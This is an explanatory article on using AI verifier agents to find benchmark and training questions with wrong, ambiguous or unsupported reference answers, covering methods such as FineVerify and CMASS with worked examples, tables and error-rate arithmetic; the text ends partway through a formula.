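# Using AI agents to check benchmark and training questions for ambiguous or wrong answers

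## What makes a question faulty, and what does a verifier agent do about it?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions, each paired with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers took to be correct. Developers run a model on the questions and report the share of its answers that match the reference answers. Many training sets have the same form. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several responses to a question, a program compares each one with the reference answer, and training makes the matching responses more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, write the reward as V(x, y, y*), which is 1 if the response y to question x matches the reference answer y* and 0 otherwise.

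Neither procedure tests whether y* is correct. If the reference answer to a sum is 42 but the right answer is 43, a model scores zero for adding correctly and one for repeating the author's mistake, so training on the question rewards the mistake.

A more capable grader does not solve the problem of a wrong answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers in four question-answering datasets with wrong ones and had thirteen models grade against the replacements. GPT-5 graded as instructed 95.1% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and the kind of replacement, so it nearly always marked a true answer wrong when the key was wrong. Weaker models often relied on their own knowledge instead. On one set of science questions, Qwen-2.5-72B followed the replaced key only 35.1% of the time, which is a defect in a grader even when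 it leads the model to accept a correct answer.

### When a question is sound

Most questions that need an agent to check them place several requirements on the answer at once. Call these the conditions, c1 to cm. Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research*, write S(ci) for the set of things that meet condition ci, and define the answer set as the overlap of all these sets:

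A = S(c1) ∩ S(c2) ∩ … ∩ S(cm)

Xia and colleagues require the answer set A to have exactly one member. Their example is a person who was born in London, graduated from Cambridge and took a doctorate at Princeton in 1938. Many people meet each condition on its own, and the intended answer is Alan Turing. The wording doesn't rule out a second person who meets all the conditions, so somebody has to check. When a condition contains a description that the reader must resolve first, such as "the birthplace of the scientist who…", they treat that description as a question with its own answer set.

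A question is sound if A contains the reference answer and nothing else. Different names for the same thing count as one answer, so "A. M. Turing" is the same answer as "Alan Turing", and 0.5 is the same as 1/2. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same allowance in its definition of a valid answer, which covers units, format and acceptable equivalents. If the question asks for a list, the reference answer is the whole list and A must equal it exactly.

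*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 423 search questions that agents and people checked together, distinguishes two kinds of condition. A condition is required if the answer becomes ambiguous without it, and confirmatory if it only corroborates an answer that the other conditions already determine. A false confirmatory condition still makes the question faulty. For example, adding "born in 1913" to the Turing example leaves A empty, because Turing was born in 1912, although anyone can tell who is meant. CMASS therefore demands evidence for confirmatory conditions too. Whether such an error should disqualify a question depends partly on its severity, which some audits grade. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an issue a 2 if it makes the task unsolvable and a 1 if a solver with enough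 expertise can work around it.

The kinds of fault follow from the definition. We can illustrate them with an invented question, "Which bridge over the River Arle carries a railway and opened in the 1930s?", whose reference answer is Holm Bridge.

| Fault | What has gone wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | A has one member, and it is not the reference answer | Holm Bridge opened in 1928. Weir Bridge opened in 1934 and carries trains. |
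| Several answers | A holds the reference answer and at least one rival answer | Holm Bridge and Weir Bridge both carry trains and both opened in the 1930s. |
| No answer | A is empty | The river's only railway bridges opened in 1928 and 1951. |
| Underspecified wording | The wording does not settle what belongs in A | "Which is the biggest bridge over the Arle?" Holm Bridge is the longest and Weir Bridge the widest. |
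| Answer gone stale | A matched the reference answer once and no longer does | "Which is the longest bridge over the Arle?" A longer one opened last year. |
| Question, answer and rationale disagree | The worked explanation in the dataset leads to another answer, or solves another question | The explanation arrives at Weir Bridge, and the recorded answer is Holm Bridge. |

The types of fault can overlap. *QuestBench* (2025), which tests whether models notice missing information, includes a simple case of underspecification: find y, given that y = x0 − x1 and x1 = 1. Every value of x0 gives a different y, so one could equally say that the question has infinitely many answers. A mismatch with the rationale (the explanation that some datasets include with the answer) is a symptom of a fault and doesn't show which part is wrong. Zhai and colleagues use rationales as a secondary signal and judge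 the problem and the answer on their own merits. In multiple-choice questions, only the listed options can be chosen, so a question can lose its only correct answer when someone cuts the list from five options to four.

The table omits one fault because it concerns evidence rather than the answer set. Holm Bridge may have opened in 1934, but if no findable record gives the date, the reference answer is unsupported even if it is true. Counting such questions as faulty is debatable. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, deliberately includes questions based on contributors' own hands-on research, which outsiders often cannot confirm from the literature. The argument for counting them as faulty is that a grader needs some reason to trust the key, and an answer that nobody else can confirm rests only on its author's word.

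### Answerer, judge and verifier agent

Three jobs in this field have overlapping names. An answerer gets only the question and tries to answer it. A judge gets the question, the reference answer and the answerer's response, and decides whether the response matches the reference answer. A verifier agent gets the question, the reference answer and tools such as search, documents or code, and checks whether the question is sound.

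Benchmark makers often deliberately limit what the judge does. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), a set of web-search questions in Chinese, instructs its judge not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. The RLVR literature confusingly calls the judge a "verifier". The answer-checking verifiers that Gupta and Joshi survey all depend on a trusted answer key, but a verifier agent does not assume the key is correct.

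Judges also make mistakes, which can look like faults in the question. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested widely used mathematics checkers on rewrites of the reference answer that were mathematically identical to it. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the configuration. When a model loses marks this way, the question is sound and the checker needs fixing.

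A case from *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a verifier's role differs from a judge's. It comes from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents. The question asks which animated film a 2023 article discusses, and says that the article's author once received the AIA Henry Adams Medal, an architecture prize. The reference answer is *The Little Mermaid*. The answerer gave the same answer, so a judge would have accepted it. The verifier checked each condition separately and found no evidence that the author and the medallist were the same person. Zhao and colleagues then checked for themselves and established that they were two different people.

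Their verifier gives each condition one of three verdicts: "supported" if the evidence confirms it, "contradicted" if the evidence refutes it, and "not found" if the evidence does neither. It marked the medal condition "not found," which was a reason to investigate further but not proof of an error. A person had to confirm the error. A verifier agent's report that a question is faulty is called a flag until someone confirms it.

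To show that a question is sound, the agent must show that the reference answer meets every condition, which takes m checks. It must also show that every other possible answer fails at least one condition, which is harder because most questions have no complete list of possible answers. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues call these two kinds of evidence inclusion and exclusion, and they count a failed search as neither. One well-documented rival answer is therefore enough to prove a question faulty. If a search finds no rivals, the question is more likely to be sound, but this isn't proof unless a source lists all the candidates.

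### Precision, recall and base rate

Two numbers measure how well an agent finds faulty questions. Precision is the share of the questions it flags that are actually faulty, and recall is the share of the faulty questions that it flags. A third number, the base rate, describes the dataset and is the share of its questions that are faulty.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate of faulty questions. Suppose an agent flags 80% of faulty questions and 5% of sound ones. If 65 of 1,000 questions are faulty, it raises 52 correct flags and about 47 false ones, for a precision of 53%. If 300 are faulty, the same agent raises 240 correct flags and 35 false ones, and its precision is 87%. If only 10 are faulty, its precision drops to about 14%. Precision on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to precision on another unless both base rates are known. Recall is harder to measure because it requires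 knowing about faults that the agent missed.

### From hand review to agents

People first did this work by hand. The best-known case is *Are We Done with MMLU* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025), a review of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects that students had collected from free online sources. To create MMLU-Redux, 14 experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, and traced them to their original sources where they could. They sorted faults into five types: an unclear question, unclear options, no correct option, several correct options, and a wrong reference answer. More than 9% of the sample was faulty. The estimate for the whole benchmark is lower, at 6.49%, because the sample drew equally from subjects of different sizes.

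Many of the faults were crude. One question's recorded answer was that sending European and American army teams to West Africa is the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks. An econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that it did not include. Other faults took some knowledge to see. Some law questions, for example, assumed US jurisdiction without mentioning it. The reviewers did not always agree on whether a question was faulty. Their Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic.

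In the Virology subject, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty. Ten leading models had scored between 55% and 60% on Virology, but they scored between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. Gema and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first. This somewhat overstates the change, because the earlier ranking covered many more models, four models tied for the new first place, and only three of the 43 sound questions separated the best of the ten from the worst. It is safer to conclude that the faults had hidden how well all ten models knew the subject.

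Gema and colleagues also tried to automate this checking with models from 2024. Claude 3 Opus, given five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs per question, reached a recall of 82.6%, but its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was only 28.7%, so most of its flags were false. The models worked from single prompts and, unlike a verifier agent, could not search again, open a source or run a calculation.

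Hand review worked for MMLU because a competent person could check most of its questions against a textbook or a web page. Newer benchmarks are hard by design, which makes them harder to review as well. *Humanity's Last Exam* did not expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Its organisers also found that one expert was often not enough, because only one of several reviewers might know of the decades-old paper that confirmed an answer. Many faults got through. The organisers put expert disagreement with their public set at 15.4%, and *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review by the research group Epoch AI that found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

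Search questions have a different problem, which comes from how people write them. The writer usually starts from an answer and adds conditions until it is hard to find. The writer therefore knows that this answer meets the conditions, but has only an impression that no other answer does. For BrowseComp-ZH, Zhou and colleagues had ten annotators with postgraduate degrees write questions this way, with instructions to make each answer unique. They then ran several AI agents on the 404 questions that had passed a difficulty check, had annotators examine any answers that differed from the intended ones, and discarded 115 of the questions as ambiguous.

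Adding reviewers may not help. Wang and colleagues argue that experts are the least likely to spell out their assumptions, because the missing context is obvious to them, and that generalist reviewers don't know enough to notice what is missing. They instead ran an auditing agent on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, about six times as many items as the 14 experts read for MMLU-Redux.

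## How does an agent check that the recorded answer meets every condition?

Checking an answer takes less searching than finding it. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared the two on BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark that supplied the questions for BrowseComp-Plus. The model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one. The checker already has a candidate answer and can include it in every query.

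FineVerify, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses this difference. They designed it to choose among answers, and also used it to audit a benchmark. A small model, either OpenAI's GPT-5-mini or Google's Gemini-3-flash, makes several independent attempts at a question. The same model then acts as the verifier, checking each answer against one fixed list of conditions, and the method picks the answer with the most support. An audit follows the same steps to examine the reference answer.

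### Splitting the question into conditions

The verifier first rewrites the question as a list of statements that evidence could confirm or refute, with placeholders for whatever the question leaves unnamed. For example, one question asks for the full name of an author's husband. The author was born in the 1950s, died between 2015 and 2022, and started a publishing company in the year an East Asian country first sent a crew into space. The author also started a magazine with a second author, who was nominated twice for a writing award in the 1990s. Gemini-3-flash turned this into ten statements, including "[author1] was born in the 1950s" and "[answer] is the full name of the husband of [author1]", using numbered placeholders to distinguish the two authors.

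At this stage the model is not allowed to answer the question or add requirements of its own. BrowseComp-Plus questions yield about 13 conditions on average, while questions from the other three benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used yield three or four.

They read 30 of each model's lists by hand. All 30 of GPT-5-mini's lists kept the meaning of the question, and so did 29 of Gemini-3-flash's. The exception was the list about the two authors. Gemini-3-flash had split the two nominations into one for "a writing award" and one for "a second writing award", which reads as two different awards. A writer nominated twice for the same award meets the question's condition but fails the model's version. In an audit, a mistake like this could cause a sound question to be flagged.

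Splitting seems to help mainly by catching wrong answers that are nearly right. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) tested a similar verifier on a web agent's answers. Without the splitting step, 87% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it missed too many other wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues compared FineVerify with a verifier that gives each answer a single confidence score. When at least one of GPT-5-mini's four attempts at a BrowseComp-Plus question was right, FineVerify picked a right one 99.2% of the time and the single-score verifier picked one 95.1% of the time, a difference of about five questions.

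Checking conditions separately helps only if the verifier has separate evidence for each one and judges each one correctly. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, had a model judge rumours from Twitter as true or false. The model reached an F1 score of 0.564 when it judged each rumour whole. They then split the rumours into parts and gave the model the correct verdict on each part. When they repeated the same bundle of evidence after every part, the score was 0.587, which was not a statistically significant gain. When they gave each part its own passages, it rose to 0.627. But with those passages and no verdicts on the parts, the score fell to 0.549, below the result for whole rumours. FineVerify provides separate evidence by searching for each condition individually.

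### Finding evidence and giving a verdict

On BrowseComp-Plus, each search returns five shortened documents, and the verifier can open any of them in full. It then marks the condition "supported", "not found" or "contradicted". Zhao and colleagues set strict terms for this:

- The verifier may not rely on what it remembers. It may use the answerer's explanation to think of search terms, but not as evidence.
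- It must read the full text of any promising document before settling on "not found".
- It must quote a passage for every "supported" or "contradicted".
- If the evidence is weak, indirect or not clearly about the right person or thing, the verdict is "not found".

Left to themselves, models tend to give definite verdicts on too little evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested two models on 300 claims, each paired with passages written for other claims. The smaller model still gave 43 definite verdicts, 27 of which matched the claim's recorded label. The larger model gave 21, of which 17 matched. With this many matches, the models were probably drawing on memory or on cues in the wording. A verifier that reaches a verdict on a benchmark question without enough evidence may likewise be recalling the answer key.

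Most of those unfounded verdicts were refutations. *LLMpedia* (2026) warns that, without an explicit rule, a model makes the same mistake of treating evidence that doesn't mention a claim as evidence against it. In an audit, that would make every gap in the document collection look like an error in the question.

Since a model can ignore its instructions, some systems enforce the rule in code. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a program replaces a definite verdict with "not enough information" unless the model has marked at least one passage as supporting that verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues use a script to check that each quotation occurs in the cited document. The script can't check whether the quotation proves the condition, so an agent also reads it in context.

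Three verdicts are a fairly coarse scale, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also have a label for conditions that the evidence only partly establishes. One of their questions, from BrowseComp-Plus, asks who wrote a letter. It describes a magazine that ran an article about a woman, and another article, 24 to 25 years later, that highlighted the letter. The agent had good evidence that Edward Winslow wrote the letter, but it had found only a book about the woman and nothing that identified the magazine or dated the second article. It marked four of the question's seven parts as covered and three as partial, whereas a check of the final step alone would have passed the question.

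Conflicting evidence is also hard to classify. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which is about judges that use non-committal verdicts too rarely, has a separate "mixed" verdict for it. FineVerify has no such verdict, and its verifier can record conflicts as "not found".

### Turning the verdicts into a score

A question about a mosque, which lists five criteria, shows how the verdicts combine. The reference answer is the Taj-ul-Masajid in Bhopal, India. Zhao and colleagues published the two verdicts that went against this answer. For the arithmetic, we assume that the other three criteria were supported and count each criterion as one condition.

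| Condition | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completed before 1990 | supported (assumed) | |
| Room for more than 150,000 people | supported (assumed) | |
| Interior of more than 400,000 square feet | not found | About 248,000 on Wikipedia, about 430,000 on two other sites |
| Walking distance from a mosque built after 1720 | supported (assumed) | |
| Walking distance from a hospital founded after 1930 | contradicted | Hamidia Hospital existed before 1927 |

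The score is the average value of the verdicts:

s = (1/m) × (v1 + v2 + … + vm)

Here m is the number of conditions and v1 to vm are the values of their verdicts. In the main version of FineVerify, "supported" is worth 1 and the other two verdicts are worth 0. The mosque therefore scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.6. The score would be 0.7 if "not found" were worth half a point, and 0.8 if it were worth a full point.

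People confirmed that the question was faulty. They lowered the area to 200,000 square feet, which is true for either figure, and changed the hospital's founding date to before 1930. The verdict on the hospital condition is a little less certain than it appears, because the verifier's published reasoning covers only one hospital, and another one nearby founded after 1930 would make the original wording true.

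### Why "not found" must not count as support

If "not found" earned full marks, an answer would get a perfect score when the search found nothing about it. A blank answer would too, because the verifier marks all of its conditions "not found". FineVerify also stops at the first perfect score, so it could accept such an answer without checking any others.

Zhao and colleagues tried three values for "not found". The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on BrowseComp-Plus and on DeepSearchQA, another set of multi-step search questions.

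| Value of "not found" | GPT-5-mini, BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5-mini, DeepSearchQA | Gemini-3-flash, BrowseComp-Plus | Gemini-3-flash, DeepSearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5 | 77.0 | 66.5 | 90.0 |
| 0.5 | 61.0 | 76.5 | 67.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 50.5 | 73.5 | 64.5 | 85.5 |

Treating "not found" as support cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy on 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions from 60.5% to 50.5%. A single attempt with no verification scored 49.5%, so the lenient rule removed nearly all the benefit of checking. Giving "not found" half credit instead of none never changed the total by more than one question.

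The damage was this large because evidence seldom refutes a wrong answer outright. In a sample of five wrong answers by GPT-5-mini, the verifier gave 31 verdicts of "not found" and only 3 of "contradicted". For Gemini-3-flash, the counts were 13 and 3. Few documents would refute a false statement about an obscure person, so the main sign of a wrong answer is a lack of supporting evidence.

An auditor should look at the verdict on each condition, not just the average. An answer that meets 12 of 13 conditions still scores 0.92. That score may be good enough for choosing between two answers, but the question may still be faulty.

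### How often people agree with the verdicts

Zhao and colleagues also reviewed the verdicts on five correct and five incorrect answers from each model. They agreed with 114 of GPT-5-mini's 118 verdicts (97%) and 142 of Gemini-3-flash's 148 (96%).

GPT-5-mini made four errors. In three, it returned "not found" for a correct answer that the evidence supported, which would raise a false alarm in an audit. In the fourth, it returned "supported" for an incorrect answer, which would leave a wrong answer undetected. Gemini-3-flash made two errors of the first kind and four of the second. Ten errors are too few to show that either model is generally more prone to one kind.

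The more conditions a question has, the more likely a false alarm becomes. GPT-5-mini gave 58 verdicts on correct answers, including three of "not found", all mistaken. If it makes this mistake independently and at the same rate on every condition, the chance of at least one false "not found" on a sound question with 13 conditions is 1 − (55/58)^13, or about 50%. This is a rough estimate from five answers, and real errors probably cluster on certain questions. Still, a checker with 97% agreement on single verdicts could falsely flag many whole questions.

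On incorrect answers, GPT-5-mini marked 26 of 60 conditions (43%) as supported, and Gemini-3-flash marked 67 of 83 (81%). Human reviewers disputed only one of the 26 verdicts and four of the 67, so wrong answers do meet many of the conditions. Some conditions don't mention the answer. If a question asks for an author's husband, for example, a model can find the right author but name the wrong husband, and the condition that the author was born in the 1950s is still met. Meeting most of the conditions is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, and a verifier can't safely check only a few of them.

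### From choosing answers to auditing questions

To find faulty questions, Zhao and colleagues looked at cases where the model reached the reference answer but the verifier still marked at least one condition "not found" or "contradicted". A failed condition usually means that the model's answer is wrong. When that answer matches the reference, either the verifier has made a mistake or something is wrong with the question or its reference answer.

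A model can reach the intended answer even when a condition is false, because it often doesn't need every condition. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) calls a subset of conditions "identifying" if they are enough to determine the answer. A solver that has found evidence for such a subset can stop without checking the remaining conditions, even if one of them is false.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for questions with several fully supported answers. They made repeated attempts and checked every answer instead of stopping at the first perfect score. Two of them then independently examined each flagged case, with optional web search, and counted a fault only if both agreed. They confirmed ten faults among 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Four questions contained a false condition, and six had more than one acceptable answer.

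The mosque question is one of the four. Another describes a sports journalist as leaving school to join the navy a year after admission, but he left after less than a year. A third describes a rapper's 2020 debut album as a debut mixtape.

The fourth is the question about *The Little Mermaid* and the AIA Henry Adams Medal. The article's author and the medallist share a name, and the question's writer apparently took them for one person. A careless verifier could make the same mistake by finding the author's name in a list of medallists and marking the condition "supported". To prevent this, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues include a rule that matching names do not establish identity. Zhao and colleagues repaired the question by rewording it to say that the medal went to a person who shares the author's name.

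These faults had survived a careful human review. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 14 student annotators spend more than 400 hours on the questions. The annotators had to mark the passages that justified each clue, and they passed 830 of 1,005 questions. They caught a similar mistake in a question that treated a book's author and an actor of the same name as one person. Chen and colleagues also removed 13 questions as ambiguous. Because they tried to collect a document for every clue, a "not found" result on this benchmark is stronger evidence of a fault than it would be on the live web, where support for the clue may exist in a form that the verifier can't reach.

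Whether all ten count as faulty depends on the definition. In three of the six questions with several answers, the answers are only different names for the same person or place, such as "Peaceful Valley" and "Peaceful Valley Gardens". For these, a longer list of accepted answers is a better fix than a new question. *Bathys* (2026), which lists errors in the original BrowseComp answers, treats spelling and name variants separately from real ambiguity. Its example of ambiguity is a question whose reference answer is Rishi Kapoor, although Matthew Avery Modine also fits. By that standard, the audit found seven faulty questions, or 3.5% of the sample instead of 5%.

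Either figure is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the unflagged questions. For the same reason, FineVerify's recall can't be calculated from the ten cases. Its precision can't be calculated either, because Zhao and colleagues report how many faults they confirmed but not how many cases FineVerify flagged.

The test for false conditions is also limited to questions where the model reaches the reference answer. The published accuracy figures imply that GPT-5-mini did so, in four attempts, on 122 of the 200 questions. If a reference answer is wrong, a capable model is likely to give a different one, and the test will miss the question. The auditing agent of Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues avoids this limitation by starting from the reference answer, whether or not any model can find it.

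## How does an agent look for a second correct answer?

Two different answers can meet every condition in a question, and checking the reference answer more carefully won't reveal the other one. Zhao and colleagues instruct FineVerify's verifier not to suggest other answers, so their audit can find a second correct answer only if the model happens to produce it in one of its own attempts.

A single document can show that an answer fits the question, but showing that it is the only correct answer requires ruling out every other candidate. Finding one other answer that fits is enough to show that the first isn't unique, but an agent that finds none may have missed one.

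The exception is a closed domain, where someone can list the candidates and check each one. Most search questions have no such lists, but *Bathys* gives an example that does. The question asks for the release year of a film with Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine, each described through another role. Each actor has a finite list of films, and only *The Dark Knight Rises* is on all three. *Bathys* still claims uniqueness only among the verified candidates, since a list can be incomplete.

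### Why writing a question backwards invites rivals

*LakeQA* (2026) reports that BrowseComp's annotators started from a known fact and added conditions until that fact was the only solution. To test whether the question was hard enough, they checked that up to five simple searches didn't turn up the answer and that the leading models of the time failed to find it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, they added more conditions. None of these tests checks for a second answer, so a question with two obscure answers can still pass.

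A writer who works backwards from the answer also never has to weigh the alternatives. *Glasseek* (2026), which generates such questions automatically, points out that checking them is straightforward because the target is already known. A solver has to keep several candidates in mind and test each one against the remaining conditions. This makes the questions hard, and it also makes the solver more likely than the writer to find a second correct answer.

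A rough calculation shows how easily a question can have a second correct answer. Suppose that 10,000 people could be the answer, and that each of four conditions is true of one person in ten, independently of the others. On average, 10,000 × (1/10)^4 = 1 person meets all four by chance, and the chance of at least one such person is about 63%. A fifth condition of the same kind lowers the average to 0.1 and the chance to about 10%.

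Adding criteria to a question, as the BrowseComp annotators did, makes a second correct answer less likely, while loosening a condition, for example from "1952" to "the 1950s", makes one more likely. Zhou and colleagues had their annotators revise a question if GPT-4o and DeepSeek both found the answer with little effort, and the suggested revisions included disguising the question's key words.

Entry 1018 of BrowseComp consists almost entirely of loose conditions. The answer must be an actor who was born between 1951 and 1959, married between 1976 and 1984, and had two children as of 2023. The actor's father was born between 1921 and 1929 and married between 1941 and 1949, and the actor went to a school founded in that same period. The question includes no name, country or film.

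*Bathys* found that the American actor Matthew Modine fits the question as well as the reference answer, the Indian actor Rishi Kapoor, because the word "school" is ambiguous. The writer may have meant an ordinary school, but the wording also allows the Stella Adler Studio of Acting, which was founded in 1949 and which Modine attended. Changing "school" to "secondary school" would not be enough to settle the matter, because someone would still have to check when Modine's secondary school was founded. *Bathys* counted both actors as correct.

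Chen and colleagues describe a simpler case among the 13 BrowseComp questions they removed as ambiguous. The question asks for the username of the person who wrote a particular story on an internet forum. The reference answer is correct, but three usernames are credited with the story, so a solver who gives either of the other two is marked wrong.

Those 13 are about 1.3% of the 1,005 questions that reached Chen and colleagues' annotators. Zhou and colleagues discarded 28% of the questions from BrowseComp-ZH as ambiguous. The two sets differ in language and authorship, but the difference in procedure probably explains much of the gap. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for supporting evidence, which annotators then checked. The annotators noticed some rival answers, but their task was not to find them. Zhou and colleagues deliberately looked for rival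 answers, with the help of several AI systems.

Even 28% is probably too low. The best system that Zhou and colleagues tested answered only 42.9% of the final questions correctly, so these systems could easily have missed rival answers too.

### A procedure that hunts for rivals

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues made the hunt for rivals a separate step in building CMASS. They took questions from BrowseComp-Plus, DeepSearchQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several documents) and Total Recall QA (many of whose questions ask for counts and other totals). They kept a question only if they could verify it from ClimbMix, a fixed collection of 553 million documents that NVIDIA assembled for training language models. Each question went through four pairs of hands:

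1. **The auditor** is an agent that divides the question's wording into spans that don't overlap, one for each condition. It links each span to the reasoning steps that establish it and records the supporting quotations. It also looks for rivals by searching for documents that list candidates, for known candidates by name and for descriptions of the category, and it inspects the top 50 results of each query.
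2. **The hunter** is a separate agent that tries to break a question the auditor has passed. It looks for rival answers, missing members of a list, conflicting values and other ways to read the wording. It may search the live web for leads, but only documents in ClimbMix count as evidence.
3. **The verifier** has a narrower job than the name suggests. It reads the passages that the hunter cites, in context, and decides whether each finding really invalidates the question or its answer.
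4. **One of the authors** reviews the question, the evidence and the hunter's findings, and then accepts the question, sends it back for repair or rejects it.

If the verifier confirms a rival answer, the question gets one more repair attempt, and it is excluded if the verifier confirms a rival again. A repaired question goes through the whole sequence again, because the author approved only the wording and evidence that the author saw. For every benchmark except HotpotQA, another agent then rechecks the accepted version.

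Splitting the work this way makes sense because an agent that has just assembled the case for an answer may not challenge it very hard. An agent told to find rival answers may report weak ones, so someone has to read the passages. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues don't measure how much each role contributes. One person makes the final decision, so there is also no measure of how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

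### What it takes to rule out a rival

The auditor can't dismiss a rival because it seems unlikely. It needs evidence of at least one condition that the rival fails. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues call this a grounded exclusion. In terms of the three verdicts, a rival is out only if at least one condition is "contradicted". The invented question about a railway bridge over the River Arle that opened in the 1930s shows the possible outcomes:

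| Rival | Carries a railway | Opened in the 1930s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weir Bridge | supported | supported | The question has a second answer. |
| Mill Bridge | supported | contradicted (1951) | The rival is excluded. |
| Abbey Bridge | supported | not found | The rival is unresolved, and the question can't pass yet. |

The Abbey Bridge example shows why a failed search must not count for or against a rival answer. If "not found" ruled out a rival, the least documented candidates would be the easiest to dismiss, and a poor search would make a question look sound. But if it counted in the rival's favour, every obscure bridge over the river would make the question faulty. A question with an unresolved rival therefore can't be accepted until someone finds the missing fact or changes the question.

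One HotpotQA question asks which award was won by the physicist who identified the Rabi cycle. The reference answer is the Nobel Prize, but Isidor Rabi won several awards. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues restricted the question to awards won after 1942 and before 1948. The documented dates of his other awards then ruled them out, so the reference answer could stay the same.

Under this rule, a sound question fails if the search can't find the fact that would exclude a rival answer, even when the collection contains that fact. This is probably acceptable for a benchmark, since losing a sound question does less harm than keeping a faulty one. An auditor who wants to estimate how many questions are faulty should count unresolved cases separately, because many of them may be sound.

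### When the answer is a list or a total

If a question asks for a list, the agent looks for correct items missing from the answer. The best evidence that a list is complete is a document that gives every item or the total number. Some questions instead limit the candidates to a fixed set, so the agent can check each one.

US states are such a domain. One Total Recall QA question is how many states have a geographic centre south of New Jersey and a lowest point either at the Atlantic Ocean or in "Mississippi County". The reference answer was 8, but the correct count is 7 because Kentucky doesn't qualify. Its lowest point is on the Mississippi River, but in Fulton County.

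When there is no full list or fixed domain to check, the auditor searches for further members in the same three ways it searches for rivals, and it must resolve every plausible candidate. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues call the result a best-effort judgement, and it does not prove that the list is complete.

A wrong list can give the right total. If the recorded list leaves out one true member and includes a false one, the count stays the same. When an answer is a total, the auditor therefore has to verify every member and every value in the calculation.

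Searching for missing members can also reveal an unstated assumption in the question. A DeepSearchQA question asks for basketball players drafted by NBA teams between 2015 and 2024 who were born in the first week of August and averaged more than 15 points per game "in a season". The reference list has three players but omits Sasha Vezenkov, who qualifies through a season in the EuroLeague, a European competition. Changing the phrase to "in an NBA season" makes the original list correct.

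Another DeepSearchQA question asks which months between 2020 and 2023 meet a condition on US petrol prices. The reference list includes August and September 2023, but the table the agents retrieved ends in April 2023. The missing data was not a reason to remove the two months from the list, but without it no one could confirm them or rule out the months after them. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues narrowed the question to 2020 to 2022, where they had data for every month.

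### What the audit kept and changed

CMASS contains 423 questions, of which 243 kept their original wording and answer. The table shows what happened to the rest. Each question appears once, and it counts under "answer changed" if its answer changed, even if other parts changed too.

| Outcome | HotpotQA | Total Recall QA | DeepSearchQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 144 | 31 | 31 | 37 | 243 |
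| Reworded | 13 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 42 |
| Condition removed | 0 | 0 | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| Narrowed | 47 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 92 |
| Answer changed | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 | 23 |

Not all of the 180 revised questions were faulty. Some revisions, like the one to the petrol question, make up for a gap in ClimbMix. The table also leaves out the questions that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues rejected, some of which were faulty. For example, they dropped a HotpotQA question about how often Margaret Atwood had been shortlisted for the Booker Prize because its answer of five was out of date.

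Not all of the 23 changed answers replaced wrong reference answers. The one in BrowseComp-Plus corrects a typing error. Some Total Recall QA answers changed because the question did. One question asked for the earliest publication year among a group of "1958 comedy films", which gives the answer away. The revised version asks when the cartoon series behind those films began, and the answer is now 1930. HotpotQA has no changed answers because its rules did not allow any.

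In the 48 Total Recall QA questions that ask for totals and the 39 DeepSearchQA questions that ask for lists, about 35% of the reasoning steps rule out a candidate. An audit that checked only whether the recorded members qualify would skip these steps.

### What an empty hunt is worth

If a search finds no second correct answer, it becomes less likely that one exists. As a simple example, suppose that 10% of questions have a second correct answer and that each search finds it half the time, independently of other searches. Among 1,000 questions, 100 would have a second correct answer. The first search would find 50 of these and the second would find 25 more. Both searches would find nothing for the remaining 925 questions, but 25 of those, or about 2.7%, would still have a second correct answer.

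In general, if a share p of questions have a rival and each hunt finds it with probability h, the chance that a rival exists after k empty hunts is

p(1 − h)^k / [p(1 − h)^k + (1 − p)]

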